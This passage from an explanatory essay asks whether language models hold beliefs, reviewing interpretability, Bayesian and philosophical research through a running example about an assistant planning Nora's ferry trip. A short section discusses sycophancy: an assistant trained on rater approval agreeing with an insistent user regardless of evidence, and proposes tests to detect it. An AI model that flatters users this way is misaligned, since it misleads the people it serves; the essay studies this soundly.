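The best-known account of how language models learn from their input begins with how they copy repeated text. Language models contain many attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Suppose a text contains "The cat sat on the mat" and later "The cat" again. One head has already marked each word with the word before it, so "sat" is marked with "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", a head in a later layer, called an induction head, finds the word with this mark and makes "sat" more probable as the next word. An induction head can work on text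 unlike anything in the training data, because it relies on repetition within the input.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Olsson and colleagues, argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, not only in literal copying. In small models, the heads appeared abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improved, and removing them made in-context learning worse. The many small corrections made during training had thus produced a network that could learn from one example, somewhat as long practice had enabled Harlow's monkeys to do.

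A copying head alone would do badly in Nora's conversation. It might help the assistant repeat that there is no Sunday ferry, but it would keep finding that sentence after she withdrew it.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared copying heads with what they call function-vector heads. When a model reads "hot, cold; tall, short", function-vector heads produce a compact representation of the task of giving opposites. If researchers add that representation to the model's activity while it processes a new word, the model does the task without examples. To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt gave models examples with the answers shuffled, replaced one head's output with its average output for correct examples, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

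They then disabled heads of each kind in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, and tested the models on 19 tasks with ten worked examples each. Disabling function-vector heads hurt performance much more than disabling copying heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling copying heads while sparing the main function-vector heads hurt performance about as little as disabling random heads.

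The earlier research reached a different conclusion largely because it measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Copying heads do matter for this improvement in all but the smallest models. During training, some function-vector heads began as copying heads and then changed, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that copying may help a network learn the more abstract method that later replaces it.

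This is consistent with *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), which describes attention heads that help models continue abstract patterns and finds that the heads' output is much like a function vector.

Copying heads are still part of the explanation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, holds that larger models still retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences, though in a more complex way. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found strong copying heads in all eight of the small models it examined. Removing the strongest one clearly impaired copying in three of them, but had a weak or undetectable effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the component of the same layer that processes each token separately did as much damage or more. All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026, and they tested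 whether a model could continue a pattern, not whether it could assess a claim.

### Inferring what kind of text this is

A different account describes what the model computes and leaves open which components do it. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that ordinary documents are coherent. Short biographies, for example, tend to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the later words of a document, a model has to infer from the earlier ones what kind of document it is. Xie and colleagues call this hidden feature a concept. The probability of the next word is then an average over all the concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the input:

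P(word | input) = Σ P(word | concept, input) × P(concept | input)

In their example, GPT-3's input states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was", and the model gives the highest probability to "Polish". Suppose, to simplify, that a model has only two concepts for the text, a list of nationalities or a list of occupations, and starts with odds of 1 to 4 on nationalities. If a nationality is nine times as likely to follow a name under the first concept as under the second, the two examples raise the odds to 81 to 4, a probability of about 95%. The model therefore predicts that a nationality comes next, and its training supplies the right one.

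Xie and colleagues proved that a model of this kind approaches the lowest possible error rate as the number of examples grows. The proof assumes that the model has learned the statistics of its training text perfectly and that the concepts are different enough to tell apart. The result is nontrivial because lists of examples are unlike normal text, in which "German" is seldom followed by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues also trained networks on artificial texts with hidden concepts. In-context learning appeared both in transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and in LSTMs, an older type that normally has no attention heads, so copying heads can't be the only mechanism for it. In a transformer, function-vector heads might carry the inferred concept.

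If the account is right, a model uses its input as evidence about what kind of text it is reading, which is not necessarily evidence about the world. A model that reads the opening of a fantasy novel should predict dragons, and that inference is good even though dragons don't exist. In the same way, the assistant might infer only that it is in a conversation in which people assume the Sunday ferry has stopped.

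In Nora's case, it's hard to tell a model that tracks the evidence from one that only predicts what people write, because people usually change their plans when they hear that their information was out of date, and either model would do the same. The two should differ where people reason badly. Mandelbaum reports that people hold on to a conclusion after learning that the evidence for it was invented. A model that imitated people might do so too, whereas one that tracked the evidence would drop the conclusion.

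### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the Bayesian account using the martingale property, which any Bayesian learner must have when the order of the observations carries no information. Roughly, a learner with this property can't change its expectations on average by making up data for itself.

The statistician who started with a uniform prior can show how this works. Suppose she has seen 50 tosses of a coin, 30 of them heads, so she estimates the chance of heads at 31/52. She now invents the next toss at random, using her own estimate, and treats it as real. If it is heads, her estimate rises to 32/53, and if it is tails, it falls to 31/53. On average she ends up where she began:

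(31/52)(32/53) + (21/52)(31/53) = 31/52

Falck and colleagues gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a series of coin tosses and had them continue it. After seeing 50 tosses, most models met the condition over the next 25, which they generated themselves, though GPT-4 often did not. More models failed when they generated 100 tosses. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model in the comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed a test about patients with a symptom and a disease. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

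They also point out that a general-purpose model can only approximate the condition, and that the chance of a lapse grows with the number of tosses. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each toss, it has a 22% chance of at least one within 25 tosses and a 63% chance within 100. Some of the failures over long sequences may therefore be poor evidence of how well the model used the 50 tosses it was given.

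Passing the test would not have shown much either. A Rescorla-Wagner learner with a strength of 0.6 and a constant rate of 0.3 would move to 0.72 after heads and to 0.42 after tails. If it generates tosses with a 60% chance of heads, its average strength after a toss is still 0.6, so it passes the test even though it gives every new observation the same weight. Falck and colleagues' other test is better at detecting such a learner because it measures whether uncertainty shrinks at the right rate as real data accumulate. The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank too slowly, while that of Mistral and the larger GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate.

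*Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a paper on using language models in social science, cites this result in arguing that the models' apparently probabilistic answers are not coherent beliefs.

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that models are not exact Bayesians. The same examples in a different order can produce a different prediction, which should not happen if order is irrelevant. They traced this effect to the way a network encodes the position of each token. But they think the better question is how much worse a model's predictions are than a Bayesian's. They measure this in bits, on a scale where predicting a fair coin costs one bit per toss. After 256 observations from a two-sided coin, a version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion parameters lost only 0.020 bits per prediction compared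 with the Bayesian, and a 14-billion version lost 0.011. (These figures are for predictions slightly adjusted to rule out extreme probabilities.)

These losses are small, but a learner with a constant rate of about 0.05 would also lose roughly 0.02 bits, so they don't show that the model takes smaller steps as it sees more data. Another of their experiments is more helpful. The smaller model had to continue a series of number pairs in which the second number depended on the first. Its average prediction correlated with the Bayesian one at 0.935 after 25 pairs and 0.988 after 100, so it was still benefiting from the additional pairs.

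Exact Bayesian inference is a demanding standard. The order of the patients also affected people's judgments about symptoms and diseases, and nobody concluded that those people had no beliefs about the disease. In simple tasks such as coin tosses, some models come close to what a statistician would expect. But a coin toss has no source that could turn out to be unreliable, so neither side of this dispute has tested how a model responds when Nora mentions the old timetable.

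### One number behind sixteen answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether attributing a belief to a model helps to predict what it will do, without addressing the mechanism. They used three kinds of uncertain question: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result. For each kind, they gave nine models 16 separate prompts about each of 500 cases.

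Some prompts required the model to state how probable the answer was. Others required a decision, often the same one in different forms. For instance, a model might have to recommend testing a patient if the chance of disease was at least 20%, decide whether to test when missing a case was four times as bad as an unnecessary test, or accept or decline a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Someone who cared only about the average result would say yes to all three at a credence above 0.2.

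Smolin and Wilder then assumed that all 16 answers to a case depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. For a new case, they inferred this number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. They required the prediction to be simple, with a higher degree of belief always making a yes more likely.

This worked very well with the most capable models. When a model had answered two cases differently, the inferred number put them in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. The predictions also held for forms of the decision, and for whole domains, that Smolin and Wilder had not used to fit their statistical model. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often accepted a bet only at a higher probability than they required for the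 equivalent decision in another form. This difference was largely absent in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

The result partly answers Evans's objection to attributing belief to the rat. The model uses the same estimate for different purposes when the prompt changes the payoffs, much as the tenant and the chemist act differently on the same belief about lead. Because the purposes come from the prompt, the experiment shows that a model can combine an estimate with a goal, but not that it has goals of its own.

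It's less clear that any single state inside the model connects the answers. All 16 prompts contained the same facts about the patient, so a model might work out each answer afresh from the patient's age and blood pressure. If it did this in a similar way each time, one number would still predict all its answers. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

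For 30 cases in each domain, they also had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, write five separate pieces of reasoning about the question and give a probability five times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted a model's decisions better than answers that followed different reasoning about the same case.

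An ideal reasoner's credence would not have changed, because there was no new evidence. Real reasoners do change their minds by thinking, because they notice something they had overlooked. But if reasoning from the same facts leads to two different probabilities, they can't both be the right response to the evidence. How serious this is depends on how far apart the answers were, and "half of the variation" could be a small amount if the answers varied little overall.

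### Unreliable sources and insistent users

A model could be perfectly coherent and still respond badly to evidence. Even if it believed everything a liar told it, one number might still predict all its bets and decisions. Smolin and Wilder did not test how a model responds when evidence is withdrawn or when someone insists on an answer, but their method is well suited to testing both.

The game Werewolf would be a good first test, because the werewolves lie. Suppose Casey accuses Jamie, and the model becomes more suspicious of Jamie. The players then vote Casey out, and the game reveals that Casey was a werewolf. The model should now drop the suspicion it based on Casey's accusation, and may count the accusation slightly in Jamie's favour. If the game instead reveals that Casey was an ordinary villager, the model should still give the accusation some weight. The two transcripts could be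 identical except for one word. An experimenter could ask all 16 questions after each transcript to see whether the revelation changed every decision about Jamie or only the probability the model stated.

The same method could show what happens when a user insists. After the first phase of training, developers often adjust a model using people's ratings of its answers. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, suggests that we are then really asking the model which likely words users and raters would most approve of. If raters like agreement, the assistant may agree with Nora because she is annoyed.

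But the assistant could agree with Nora without changing its mind. If it told her that she was right about the ferry but still accepted a bet that implied a high chance of a Sunday sailing, it would only be deferring to her. If its bets, plans and probabilities all changed, her insistence would have affected its estimate, which would be a worse response to the evidence.

Models can abandon a claim given in their input. Those that Slocum and colleagues had only instructed to accept a false claim often gave it up in debate. To find out whether the arguments or just the persistence changed the models' answers, researchers would have to compare several turns of good argument with as many of bare contradiction. They should also include cases in which the user is right and the model wrong, because a model that never gave way would do well on a test in which the user was always mistaken.

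### Whether the measurements track a credence

All these tests infer a degree of belief from a model's outputs. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, doubt that researchers know how to do this. They take a degree of belief to be a real mental state that helps cause behaviour, and think it plausible that language models have such states, though the evidence is inconclusive. For example, a model that describes a simulated room after moving around it might have degrees of belief about where things are, or it might rely on statistical patterns in language. Probes that detect truth inside a model are also inconclusive, because a probe could in principle succeed by detecting something like a desire, if the model's desires happened to correlate with the truth.

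Keeling and Street criticise three ways of measuring credences. The simplest is to ask the model how confident it is. But the answer comes from a random draw among possible tokens, so the model might say 75% one time and 90% the next.

Researchers can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers. The result then depends on settings that the user chooses. A model gives each possible token a score x, and turns the scores into probabilities using a number T, called the temperature:

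P(token k) = exp(xₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ/T)

Suppose a model's only possible answers are "yes" and "no", with scores of 2 and 1. The probability of "yes" is 73% at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and 62% at 2. The model's weights and scores are the same in each case, so its confidence hasn't changed. Keeling and Street accept that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is a reasonable choice, but they see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match the model's confidence in it.

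A third method is to read the probability of "yes" directly. This is the probability that a certain word comes next, whereas a credence concerns a claim. The model could also have said "sure" or "absolutely", so perhaps researchers should add up the probabilities of all such words. But if a model gives "yes" a probability of 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief. The probabilities also change when the question is worded differently.

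Smolin and Wilder's approach addresses part of this problem. They treat each answer as a noisy sign of the belief rather than as the belief itself, and combine answers to many differently worded prompts at a temperature of 1. For the best models, they found that a single stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Keeling and Street were right that such a report is partly a matter of chance, but this seems to matter little in these models.

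Smolin and Wilder show that a model behaves as if it had a certain degree of belief. Some philosophers, known as interpretationists, think that a system has a belief if assuming so predicts its actions well enough, and that having the belief involves nothing more. Keeling and Street's deeper worry remains, because they want a state that causes the behaviour. To find one, researchers would need the same kind of test as for truth probes, in which they alter whatever inside the model matches the inferred degree of belief and check whether all its answers change.

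### Evidence from a shared world

Shanahan's objection would stand even if researchers found such a state. He imagines a simple question-answering system, BOT, and a person, Bob, who both correctly tell their friend Alice that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Bob could look at a map, ask someone or argue the point, but BOT can do none of these. Shanahan holds that having a belief about the world we share requires the ability to update beliefs appropriately in light of evidence from that world. BOT lacks this ability, so he thinks it contains knowledge only as an encyclopedia does.

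This requirement is reasonable and close to evidence-sensitivity, but a model in a conversation may not fail it completely. Nora wrote her message because her cousin had read a real timetable, so the world has affected the assistant's input, if only through two people. People form many of their beliefs about distant places in the same way. The important difference is that Nora can also go to the harbour and look.

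Tools reduce this difference. Suppose the assistant can search the web and finds a Sunday sailing on the ferry company's site. Shanahan considers a system like this, which regularly consults a trustworthy source and corrects its language model accordingly. He grants that there is a stronger case for speaking of belief here, but insists that the word would apply to the whole system and not to the model, which still only predicts sequences. He adds that when Alice checks a fact, the change in her reflects her life among other speakers in a shared world, with a common evolutionary heritage.

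Shanahan's point about the whole system seems right, and a defender of machine belief can easily accept it. Nobody thinks that a person's visual cortex has beliefs by itself. His point about shared life is harder to accept as a general condition for belief, because a chimpanzee that sees a stone come out of a box may form a belief about the box without ever having belonged to a community of speakers. Shanahan could reply that he is asking only when a *sentence* expresses a belief. But then his argument leaves open whether a system has beliefs that guide its searches and plans, whatever its sentences express.

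A search result enters the model's input as text, just as Nora's message did. Tools therefore give the model better evidence without ensuring that it gives that evidence more weight. An assistant that could look up the timetable but always followed the latest message would have access to the world without responding to it properly.

Shanahan describes a model that takes in an image and answers that it shows a dog. The model may be responding to a kennel, because the two often appear together in its training data. This is much like the problem of the bird and the two butterflies, and nobody would say that the bird can't see. A system that could move the camera would be in a better position, since it could look inside the kennel. In SayCan, a robot that Shanahan discusses, a language model rates how useful each action would be, and a separate module uses the robot's sensors to judge whether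 the action is possible. If a sponge the robot needs is missing, its choice changes, but the language model's rating stays the same because only the other module responds to the scene.

### Beliefs that end with the conversation

When Nora closes the conversation, whatever the assistant took from her cousin's message is gone unless the software has saved it. The next user's assistant, running on the same weights, may plan a return on Sunday. This seems different from Kai's belief about garden snails, which lasted for days without Kai thinking about it.

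A belief need not last long, because the role that functionalists describe has no minimum duration. Someone who glances at a clock believes for a minute or two that it is ten past three, and then forgets. A person with severe amnesia can believe that there is tea in her cup, and act on that belief, although she will have forgotten it in an hour. While she has the belief, it can respond to evidence and combine with her desires as well as anyone else's.

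It is harder to say whether the belief belongs to the model or to an instance of it. Smolin and Wilder define the model as a set of weights, and an instance as those weights together with a particular text. If the belief belonged to the model, the model would be contradicting itself in thousands of conversations at once, whereas if it belongs to the instance, Nora's assistant and the next user's can disagree as two people might. Smolin and Wilder's experiment on reasoning supports a mixed answer. Different instances gave answers similar enough to help predict one another's, presumably because of what they had learned in training, but each instance was usually a better predictor of its own answers.

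The model does no computation for Nora between replies. A dreamless sleeper is partly similar, and still believes that Paris is in France. If a belief is a pattern of dispositions, a paused conversation may have one, because the weights and the stored text together would produce certain answers if she asked. If a belief has to be a stored representation, the text is a candidate, but only as part of a system that can read it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes addresses in a notebook and relies on it as other people rely on memory. They argue that he believes the museum is on 53rd Street even before he looks it up.

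Many assistants can now save notes, much as Otto does in his notebook. Suppose Nora's assistant saves the note "no Sunday ferry" and adds it to the input when she plans another trip a month later. The information now lasts much longer, but the note doesn't include its source. If Nora mentions in the new conversation that her cousin had been reading an old timetable, the assistant cannot connect this to the note and may well keep planning around it. With the note "Nora's cousin says there is no Sunday ferry", the assistant could have reconsidered.
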